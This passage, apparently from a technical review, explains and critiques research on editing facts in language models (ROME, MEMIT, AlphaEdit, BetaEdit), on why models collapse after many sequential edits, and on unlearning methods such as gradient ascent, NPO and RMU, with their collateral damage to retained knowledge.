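Fluency scores have a similar weakness. Meng and colleagues measured repetition in the edited models' text and found almost no difference between ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning. But 15 volunteers who compared the texts judged ROME's to be somewhat less fluent.

### Predicting damage from inside the model

All these tests require someone to choose the right questions. An internal measure, such as the interference coefficient p, could instead predict which facts an edit is likely to disturb. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler measure, CLaRE, in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. For each of two facts, CLaRE takes the running vector at the subject's last token, at the last of the layers that editing methods usually change. It then computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

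A test of CLaRE, a measure of how similar two facts are, used 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models and five editing methods. For each pair, one fact was edited, and the damage to the other was measured by how far the model's output scores for it moved and by the change in the log-probability of its original answer. The rank correlation between similarity and damage, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.70 and 0.92 for CLaRE. It was only 0.31 to 0.69 for an older measure, which compares the gradients of the two facts over all the model's weights. Most of the damage occurred in pairs with a similarity above about 0.7.

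These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work on ordinary pairs. Baser and colleagues chose pairs covering a wide range of output changes, which makes them easier to rank than a random sample, where most changes may be small. Their results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the movement of the output scores, but a layer-by-layer analysis with the same set-up gives 0.62 to 0.71. They did not compare CLaRE with p, which also accounts for the other keys in the layer.

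High similarity doesn't guarantee damage either. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but moving Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of Stockholm by 0.07, which is a change of about 7% in its probability. Baser and colleagues also describe a change of 2.12 in the log-probability of "Dutch" as the language of the Dutch Republic as a minimal effect, though with natural logarithms that is a factor of more than eight in probability. Whether the model still gives the correct answer after such a change depends on that answer's margin over the alternatives and on whether its probability rose or fell. This measure doesn't show the direction of the change.

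The experiments by Liu and colleagues show a similar limit for measures of change inside the edited layers. They recorded how far MEMIT's edits moved those layers' outputs for other keys. Within each dataset, this measure ranked the protection settings in the same order as KL divergence, but it could not predict how much a different set of edits would change the model's answers. At the usual setting, the zsRE edits moved the outputs of every edited layer less than the CounterFact edits did, yet their KL divergence was higher, at 0.659 compared with 0.431.

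## What happens after many edits

To keep a model up to date, someone would have to update thousands of facts. They can calculate all the edits together in a batch or make them one at a time as facts change. Making them one at a time can break a model that would still work after the same edits in a batch.

The earlier keys for the capitals of France, (1, 0), and Japan, (0.6, 0.8), show the difference. If C is the identity matrix and we use ROME to edit France and then Japan, the second edit shifts the output for France by 0.6 times the change in the output for Japan, so France no longer gets the value we chose for it. In a batch calculation, we look for one matrix that returns both new values. One exists here because neither key is a multiple of the other.

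Many experiments combine batch and sequential editing, for example by applying 100 batches of 100 edits one after another. A total of 10,000 edits can therefore be applied in one step, 100 steps or 10,000 steps.

### Thousands of edits in one batch

ROME returns the new value exactly, whatever that costs the other facts. To edit many facts at once with MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, looked instead for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old and new facts together. Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, K₁ and V₁ the new ones, and let C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. If W was the best matrix for the old facts, then W C₀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. The best matrix for all the facts, W + Δ, satisfies

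(W + Δ)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation and writing R = V₁ − W K₁ for the changes we want in the outputs gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The term K₁K₁ᵀ accounts for overlap among the new keys, which a sequence of separate ROME edits leaves out. As in ROME, C₀ has to be estimated from sampled text. MEMIT uses the average outer product of the sampled keys, multiplied by a weight λ that is typically 15,000.

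For a single edit, the formula moves the output s/(1 + s) of the way to the new value, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If s is 4, the output moves 80% of the way. Quadrupling λ reduces s to 1, so the output moves only 50% of the way, which protects the other facts better but may leave the edit too weak.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the running vector after layer 8 that would give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After changing each layer, MEMIT runs the model again, because the change alters the keys of the layers above.

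Earlier studies had tried at most 75 edits. Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and compared the result with that of 10,000 successive ROME edits.

| GPT-J | New object beats old one | Same, reworded prompt | Neighbouring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |

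ROME's scores are no better than random guessing between the two objects. MEMIT succeeded on 97.2% of the edits to GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. But the comparison with ROME changes both the method and the procedure for applying edits, so it doesn't show how well MEMIT works when edits are made one at a time.

### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested the effects of many successive edits on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They applied random sets of CounterFact statements, each about a different subject, one by one. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether the newest edit had worked, whether earlier edits still held, and how well the model performed on four language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

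With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and some of its skill at the language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made it forget almost everything. It could no longer do the language tasks or learn new edits.

With ROME, such a collapse came from a single edit rather than a gradual build-up. When Gupta and colleagues applied the edit that triggered the collapse to a fresh model, it broke that model too. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

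MEMIT lasted longer than ROME, collapsing on GPT-J after about 1,400 single edits. Until then, it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. The edit that triggered the collapse did not cause one when applied to a fresh model, so in this case the earlier edits contributed to it.

### Too many facts, or too many steps?

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the collapse after many edits comes from applying updates in sequence, not from the edited layers running out of room. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and its relative AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 successive CounterFact edits, while a single batch of 10,000 still worked and left the model's general language ability largely intact. The layers could hold all 10,000 new facts, so a lack of room can't explain the failures at 2,000.

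The same paper gives a rule for single edits that reaches the batch solution after every step:

W_new = W + (v − W k) kᵀ A⁻¹.

Here A is the weighted sum of the outer products of all the protected and edited keys, including the new one, scaled so that each edited key has weight 1. The rule corrects only the difference between the value we want and what the current matrix returns, and it takes every earlier edit into account through A. The order of the edits makes no difference in exact arithmetic, though in practice rounding errors can build up from step to step.

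Researchers have proposed several explanations of what goes wrong in the usual methods.

### Overlapping keys

The interference that Hu and colleagues blame for the collapse affects earlier edits as well as the original facts. If this interference is the main cause, adding the keys of earlier edits to the matrix that the method inverts should help. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B. With the earlier keys included, the model gave 95.6% of the new answers after 2,000 single edits and scored 59.8 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Without them, it gave none of the new answers and scored 10.

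They also increased the overlap on purpose by editing at the last token of the prompt, often a word such as "is" that many prompts share, instead of at the last token of the subject's name. Even with the earlier keys included, the success rate after 300 edits fell from 96.8% to 54.7%, and by 2,000 edits the model had collapsed. This fits the overlap explanation well, although moving the edit also changes which information the key contains and which attention layers can still use the new value.

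Protecting earlier edits also helps preserve MMLU scores, even though the exam is unrelated to them. Liu, Liu and Li argue that this happens because the protection keeps the total change to the weights smaller. They prove that the change is smaller for updates that never point against one another.

### Growing weights

*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) rose steadily under four editing methods, while the model's scores on eight other tasks fell. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports the same growth in Llama 3 8B. Over runs of up to 10,000 edits, the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and to twice those values with AlphaEdit. The norms of the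 matrices in the other layers did not change. Since every layer adds its output to the same running vector, a layer with much larger outputs could outweigh the others.

A little overlap between updates is enough to produce such growth. Suppose we add 10,000 updates that each have norm 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has norm 100. If their average cosine similarity is just 0.01, the sum has norm

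√(10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1,005.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives upper limits on this growth. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits. It rises only logarithmically for methods that include the earlier keys, because the t-th update shrinks roughly as 1/t. It stays constant for the batch solution.

These limits match the order in which the methods fail, but they don't predict when a model will break. AlphaEdit's limit grows logarithmically with the number of edits, t, and ln t rises only from 7.6 at 2,000 edits to 9.2 at 10,000. Such slow growth seems unlikely to cause the sudden failure at around 2,000 edits on its own.

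### Damage to the strongest directions

Where a change falls in the matrix may matter more than how large it is. Any matrix is a sum of parts σ u vᵀ, each of which detects one input direction v and writes one output direction u with strength σ, its singular value. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracked the largest and smallest singular values of an edited matrix. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the directions u and v in the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B.

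They first rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest parts. Parts making up 5% of the total strength recovered about 63% of the model's score on four language tasks. Next they sorted the parts into ten groups by strength and added random changes of equal norm to one group of input directions at a time. Changes to the strongest groups caused sharp losses, while changes to the weakest three had almost no effect. The norm of a change therefore cannot fully explain its effect on the model.

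Finally, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. The scores were stable for about ten rounds but had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth, when the strongest directions were nearly at right angles to their original positions. The timing does not fit perfectly, because the scores began to fall rapidly after round 10, while the combined measure of the strongest parts dropped sharply only after about round 15.

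The perturbation test also has a simpler interpretation. Zhang and colleagues fixed the size of the weight change, but not the size of the resulting change in the layer's output. If ordinary keys have large components along the strongest input directions, changing the weights along those directions alters more outputs. The test would then confirm that edits do harm when they affect directions that many keys use, which is close to the overlap explanation.

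A proposed remedy, REVIVE, deletes any part of an update that touches the strongest directions. With this filter, MEMIT achieved 83.5% success on zsRE questions after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 100 rounds, whereas plain MEMIT deteriorated quickly. But the filter also makes each update smaller, so the improvement may come from that rather than from protecting the strongest directions.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point to the weakest directions instead. They study the layer's activity rather than its weights, and divide the change in activity along each direction by its usual size there. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the largest relative changes were in directions with very little activity. We would expect this from the division alone, because dividing by a very small number makes even a small change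 look large. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these directions carry anything important, and a direction the model hardly uses may not matter.

### A shift that every edit shares

Shifts in unrelated directions mostly cancel, but any part that all the edits share would add up. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that real edits have such a shared part. They studied methods that base each update on a gradient, which gives the change in the layer's output that would most quickly make the new answer more likely. They split this gradient into its average over all edits and a remainder specific to the current one. The methods that still work after many edits all use what they call lifelong normalisation. These methods keep a running mean and standard deviation for each entry of the gradient, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before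 calculating the update.

In GPT-J, successive updates were almost at right angles to each other with normalisation and far from it without, which supports the idea of a shared part. The most striking evidence for normalisation's importance is weaker than it looks, because removing it seems to have left Mistral 7B practically unedited. After about 20,000 edits, the success rate was 78.9% with normalisation and 39.1% without, and the unedited model also scored 39.1%. The other scores without normalisation were within 0.1 points of the unedited model's wherever we can compare them. Ma and colleagues call this result a collapse, but they report that on Llama 3 8B the updates became too small to teach the new facts.

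Normalisation rescales each update as well as subtracting its shared part, so a fairer test would keep the scaling and omit only the subtraction. Another result fits their explanation better. The second half of a long run of edits went better when the first half was applied before it, as we would expect if the earlier edits improved the estimate of the mean.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

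All these explanations describe the same total change, D = W_n − W_0, where W_n is the matrix after n edits. Overlapping updates add up, their sum has a large norm, and a large enough sum also rotates the strongest directions. To separate them, we could take D from a model that has just collapsed and make several altered copies:

- one without the parts that touch the strongest singular directions of W_0
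- one without the output direction that the edits have in common
- one that no longer responds to the keys of a few hundred unedited facts
- a control without a random part of similar size.

We would rescale every copy to the norm of D, add each to W_0 and retest the model. If the norm caused the damage, all four models should stay broken. If removing the strongest directions or the shared direction repairs the model and the control does not, the part we removed caused the damage. If overlap is the cause, the third copy should restore the few hundred protected facts, while other facts with overlapping keys stay lost. We would also have to check that a repaired model still gives the new answers, since removing the edits would repair any model.

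### Editing where other keys have no component

AlphaEdit tries to prevent damage to old facts altogether. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply each update by a matrix P that removes every direction the protected keys use. If P K₀ = 0, then

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀,

so the layer's outputs for the protected keys stay exactly the same.

Consider a layer with three hidden neurons and two protected keys, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Neither key uses the third direction, so P has a single 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. We want to change the output for the key k = (0.6, 0, 0.8) by δ. If we ignore a small penalty that AlphaEdit puts on large updates, the projected update is

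δ (0, 0, 1.25).

The projected update gives δ × 0.8 × 1.25 = δ for the edited key and zero for both protected keys. But it also changes the output for a fact whose key, (0, 0.6, 0.8), was not in the sample. That change is 0.8 × 1.25 × δ = δ, whereas the plain outer product δ kᵀ would have changed the output by only 0.64 δ. Projection puts the whole edit into the one direction left free, so the output for an unprotected fact that uses this direction can change more than it would with the plain outer product.

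In real models, the guarantee fails even for the sampled keys. Fang and colleagues estimate the protected directions from about 100,000 keys, far more than the number of hidden neurons. Together these keys usually have some component in every direction, so no direction is completely free. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the sum of the sampled keys' squared components along it, which is its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, is below 0.01.

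Adding a third protected key, (0.995, 0, 0.1), to the example raises the smallest eigenvalue from zero to 0.005, which is small enough that AlphaEdit still treats its direction, (−0.05, 0, 0.999), as free. The same edit now changes the outputs for the first and third protected keys by about 6.5% of δ, in opposite directions. Thousands of such changes may do harm, although a single one does not.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The new object was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edits, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and scores on six general tasks held up after 3,000 edits. But the share of neighbouring facts that stayed intact fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

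### Measuring the leak

BetaEdit's developers defined leakage as the norm of the change in the outputs for the protected keys:

leakage = ‖(W + Δ) K₀ − V₀‖.

AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, though it would have stayed at zero if the method's guarantee were exact. It was often larger than the leakage from MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores the penalty that AlphaEdit had dropped for disturbing protected keys. It also recalculates P about every 1,000 edits to protect the new facts along with the old. Liu, Liu and Li compared the methods over thousands of single CounterFact edits, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer ranked first.

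| Method | Llama 3 8B, 5,000 edits | Llama 3 8B, 10,000 edits | GPT-J, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with earlier keys included | 87.1% | 0% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 86.0% |

Without the penalty, BetaEdit made Llama 3 8B collapse within 5,000 edits, so controlling the leak clearly mattered there. Controlling it made little difference in GPT-J, which did not collapse under AlphaEdit either. A leak that ruins one model can therefore be tolerable in another. GPT-J's MMLU score stayed at about 25, close to what guessing would give, so the test could not reveal any loss of general knowledge.

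Merging edits from several sources can also change a model in protected directions. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) imagined hospitals or banks that edit copies of one model separately and merge the updates without sharing the underlying facts. They split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten such clients. Each client's update stayed almost entirely within the permitted directions, but an existing merging rule multiplied the updates by matrices that mixed permitted and protected directions. As a result, about 14% of the merged update, measured by norm, was outside the permitted directions. Edit success fell from 97.1% to 79.7%, and the neighbourhood score from 64.4% to 60.2%. A merging rule that takes P into account kept the merged update within the permitted directions and prevented most of the drop in scores.

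### The longest runs

The number of update steps can matter more than the number of facts edited. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, AlphaEdit made 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in 200 steps of 100, and 86.1% of them were still correct at the end. In BetaEdit's tests, AlphaEdit made 10,000 edits one at a time to the same model, on the same kind of question, and none were correct at the end. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if repeated updating, rather than a lack of space, causes the collapse.

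| Method | Model | Edits | Edits per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 1 | 73.2% of edits succeeded; MMLU score 57.4 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 100 | 83.5% of edits succeeded |
| StableEdit | Llama 3 8B | 500,000 | 100 | 72.4% of edits succeeded, 66.9% when reworded |

Ma and colleagues used their analysis to build StableEdit, which refines the method described in *UltraEdit* (2025). StableEdit adds a short warm-up, so that the running mean is already reliable when the real edits begin, and corrects for correlations between entries of the gradient. The researchers ran it for up to two million edits on another dataset. *UltraEdit* had already reported stable editing scores at that length.

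Much less is known about what else such a model can still do. Ma and colleagues tested StableEdit on general language tasks only up to 30,000 edits, where its performance stayed close to the unedited model's. The UltraEdit paper did not evaluate the edited model's wider performance after two million edits. At 500,000 edits, StableEdit's score on unrelated questions had risen from 38.9% to 53.8%. If the edits had not affected other facts, this score should have stayed the same. As with MEMIT's rising zsRE score, the model may have learned the dataset's answer format, which could hide the loss of individual facts. In BetaEdit's shorter run on Llama 3 8B, the score on unrelated facts fell from 21.8% to 10.2%, even though the MMLU score remained high.

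A model can also use new facts without having its weights changed, if software looks them up in a separate store and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues compared a simple version of this lookup with methods that edit the weights, varying the number of edits and the complexity of the facts. The lookup did better in every condition they tested.

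## What unlearning does to the facts that should stay

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a fact rather than replace it, such as a phone number the model has memorised or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove such knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping everything else. A sample of other text or questions, called the retain set, represents everything else.

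An edit writes a new value into the memory, so we can check whether the layer returns it. Unlearning only removes information, so it needs a different test. The usual standard is a model trained from the start without the forget set. If asked for a seven-digit phone number it had never seen, that model would give each possible number a probability of roughly one in ten million. An unlearned model that gives the true number a much lower probability also falls short of the standard, because it treats that number differently from the others.

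Retraining a large model costs too much to be practical. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for a substitute. It should stop the model from giving the forgotten answers, work even on reworded questions the model has not seen, leave the model's other answers much the same, and cost less than retraining.

### Gradient ascent

Training normally lowers the loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, usually while training continues as normal on the retain set. The two goals make up one quantity to minimise:

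L = L_retain − λ L_forget.

Each term on the right is an average of −ln p over its set, and λ sets how strongly the model should forget.

Plain gradient ascent keeps changing the shared weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, because the forget loss has no upper limit and the gradient on the correct token's score grows as the answer becomes less likely. Each step lowers that score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. This factor is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.999 at p = 0.001.

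Newer versions reduce this push. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested two of them. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's loss by p^α. With their α of 0.1, a token at p = 0.9 keeps 99% of its weight and one at p = 0.001 keeps half. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave the same answer. Its push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

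2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.5, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was.

To see what happens to a retained fact, write g_f for the gradient of the forget loss and g_r for the gradient of the loss on that fact. A small ascent step of size η changes the retained fact's loss by about

η g_f · g_r.

The fact suffers if the two gradients point in similar directions, and ordinary training on the retain set has to repair the damage.

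A forget set does needless damage to other facts when it includes information the model never memorised. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested such sets and found that the unmemorised information contributed little to the intended forgetting. Its gradients overlapped with the retain gradient far more than those of the memorised facts did, and they caused most of the harm. The size of the push probably adds to the harm, because an answer the model never learned has a low p from the start and so gets almost the full push.

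### Steering the activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method called RMU, which changes the model's internal vectors instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. It picks a layer and a random direction u, and then trains the model to minimise

L = average of ‖h − c u‖² on forget text + γ × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text.

Here h is the running vector after the chosen layer, and h₀ is the same vector in the original model. c sets the length of the target vector, and γ sets how strongly RMU protects retain text. Every token's vector on forget text moves towards the same meaningless target, which leaves later layers little useful information. The vectors should stay where they were on retain text.

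RMU usually changes the feed-forward weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. Any facts stored in later layers stay in the weights, although the model may no longer be able to retrieve them.

### The retain–forget curve

Stronger unlearning removes more of the facts it targets but also damages more of the other facts, so the result depends on when training stops. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Llama 3 8B using RWKU, a test of forgetting real-world knowledge. The forget and retain scores in this table measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. The retain questions are about facts close to the forgotten ones.

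| Method | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| KARU | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 7.8 points and NPO lowered it by 15.5, but NPO also made the model forget far more. We can't tell which method is better, because gradient ascent might have lowered the score just as much if it had run for longer. Xu and colleagues' method, KARU, uses reinforcement learning to target the tokens that express a fact. It made the model forget more than NPO did at almost the same retain score, which is a clearer improvement. MMLU scores again did not reveal the loss of neighbouring facts.

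A retain–forget curve makes such comparisons fairer. Researchers measure forgetting and retention at many strengths of unlearning and plot one against the other. A method is better if it does less damage at every level of forgetting. Lee and colleagues produce the points cheaply by blending the original weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θ:

(1 − a) θ₀ + a θ, for a = 0, 0.05, 0.10, … 1.

They then compare either the areas under the curves or how much each model has forgotten when its general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original value.

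### Damage close to the forget set

An average retain score can hide which facts pay for the forgetting. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked this out for linear regression, where the prediction for an input x is the dot product θ · x. As with overlapping keys, each ascent step on a forgotten example x_f changes the prediction for a retained example x_q in proportion to the overlap x_q · x_f. Compared with retraining, the expected squared error on the retained example rises by about

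C (x_q · x_f)²,

where C is the same for every retained example. An example with an overlap of 0.6 therefore suffers 36 times as much as one with an overlap of 0.1.

Training on the retain set does not fully solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that gives the examples to be forgotten random labels. If training includes the whole retain set, the model eventually agrees with a retrained one on that set, but it can still be wrong on other inputs that overlap with the forget set. For a language model, this would mean that retain training protects the facts in the retain set better than related facts outside it. However, the networks they trained were image classifiers.

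Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They measured how far each retained item was from the forget set in the model's internal vectors, and how much the model's answers on that item changed after unlearning. Unlearning damaged the closest items most. When they trained more often on these items, the retain score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forget score changed by at most half a point. This supports the idea that nearby facts need the most protection. But the retain score covers only neighbouring facts, so it would not show whether training less on more distant facts harmed them.

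How well connected a fact is can also affect how thoroughly it disappears. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, made four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters forget either the Harry Potter books or a decade of US senators. They built a network of the people, places and things mentioned together in the source texts, and gave a question a higher score if it named more entities near the centre.

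Before unlearning, the models recalled the high-scoring facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other answers, the correlation was negative in every domain and model, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the better-connected facts were now less likely to be recalled. With another method, which trains the model to give generic continuations, the correlation stayed positive at 0.16 to 0.33.

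Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares its weights with many others in the forget set, so each ascent step on one of those facts damages it too. A simpler explanation is that central characters appear in more of the forget examples and so get more ascent steps. The correlations are weak, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. These facts were all meant to be forgotten, but if shared weights do spread the damage, retained facts connected to them should also be at risk. The experiment did not measure damage to those retained facts.

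### Six models with different degrees of separation

These studies compare facts within a model. To test whether entanglement between two bodies of knowledge causes damage, researchers need models that differ in entanglement but are trained on the same data and undergo the same unlearning methods. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six such models, each with 254 million parameters, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, which supplied about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group, and all other articles were the retain set.

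To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had introduced this technique to gather unwanted knowledge in a known set of weights. In each of the 16 blocks, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons for biology. Training then depended on the text:

- Biology text changed only the reserved weights.
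- For a random 10% of other text, the software switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- The remaining 90% of other text changed all the weights as usual.

One model was trained without masking, and the others with masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. The original technique deletes the reserved weights after training, but here they were kept, and the unlearning methods used no information about them.

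Wybitul and colleagues checked the separation with three measures. For a sample of texts from each group, they averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each text, so that each text became a point and each group a cloud of points. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions. By all three measures, more masking separated biology further from the retain set, with the largest jump between 40 and 60% masking.

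They then applied WGA, RMU and a third method, weight divergence regularisation (WDR), to every model. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, and it never uses the forget set. They compared the models at the point where each one's loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which makes its perplexity on that text about 1.5 times as high. To measure the harm to what the model should retain, they used the rise in its loss on retain text by that point.

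| Method | Retain cost of the most separated models, compared with no masking |
|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times lower |
| RMU | about 4 times lower |
| WDR | about 1.3 times lower |

The result is clearest for WGA, where the models with at least 60% masking formed one group and the rest another. For WDR, the differences were small and the error ranges overlapped. We might expect a weaker effect because WDR does not target biology. Even at its worst, RMU did about a hundredth as much harm to the facts that should stay as WDR did, so reducing that harm fourfold matters little in practice. The RMU model with 20% masking was an exception, doing about as well as the most separated models.

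The adjacent articles are a harder test because none of the methods trained on them. Under WGA, the damage to these articles was again about four times as high in the unmasked model as in the most separated ones. Under WDR, the models ranked in the same order as before, but their error ranges overlapped. Under RMU, there was no clear order.

Wybitul and colleagues consider this direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but they note that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking alters the whole training process and may change other properties of the model. For example, masking moves biology knowledge into a small set of weights as well as separating its vectors from the others, and either change could make unlearning cleaner. The experiment rules out differences in the data and in the unlearning methods as explanations, which earlier studies of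 entanglement had varied instead. It covers a whole subject in small models, so the fourfold figure may not apply to single facts or to large models.

### Erased or only hidden

A model can pass tests of forgetting and still hold the fact. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified, in two open models, weight vectors that each encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running, so it can resurface later.

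LACUNA can be used to check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, because Boglioni and colleagues chose which weights would store its facts. They trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on data about 1,200 invented people, such as their email addresses and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings and the last two blocks. Text about a group's members changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all the weights. Three groups supplied the facts to forget and three the facts to retain.

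They also tried giving each group 1 or 2% of the weights, but neither model then memorised the data well enough to be useful. Facts may be harder to train into so few scattered weights. Lack of room is unlikely to be the reason, because even 1% of the smaller model is on the order of 10 million weights, which should be ample for 200 people at the usual 1 or 2 bits per parameter.

Boglioni and colleagues scored a method's precision by how often a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups' share showed more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, a simplified form of NPO called SimNPO, scored only 0.515, even though the researchers used the most favourable of several ways to measure each method's changes.

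For comparison, they built an oracle that is given the weights assigned to the three forget groups and changes only those. It combines simple gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. Its precision was 0.915. The next table gives the share of answer tokens that the smaller model still got right. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change.

| Method | Email, forget | Email, retain | Birth city, forget | Birth city, retain |
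|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 85.1% |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0% | 100% |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 6.8% | 72.7% |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The oracle kept every retained answer, including those about phone numbers and driver's licences. It didn't always forget the most, leaving 6.3% of the phone-number tokens compared with 1.7% for SimNPO. Forgotten email addresses were much less likely to resurface after unlearning with the oracle than with the other methods, but SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and licences. Precise targeting therefore seems to help with erasure, but a method can do well on a standard test without it.

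LACUNA makes retention easier than it might be in practice. The forget and retain questions always concern different kinds of data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, because some methods did badly when both sets used the same kind. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places.

### Does it help to know the location?

Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reached a different conclusion. They used 4,000 questions about invented authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained all of each model's weights on the retain set, then trained only a random 10% of the columns of W_out on the forget set. Next they tried to unlearn the forget set by changing either those same columns or another random 10%.

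Targeting the true location made no statistically significant difference in any comparison, across four unlearning methods. For WGA on Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the retain–forget curve was 0.593 with the right columns and 0.586 with the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues then trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set, and training the wrong columns worked about as well as training the right ones. As Hase and colleagues found for editing, a change in one place can cancel what another place contributes.

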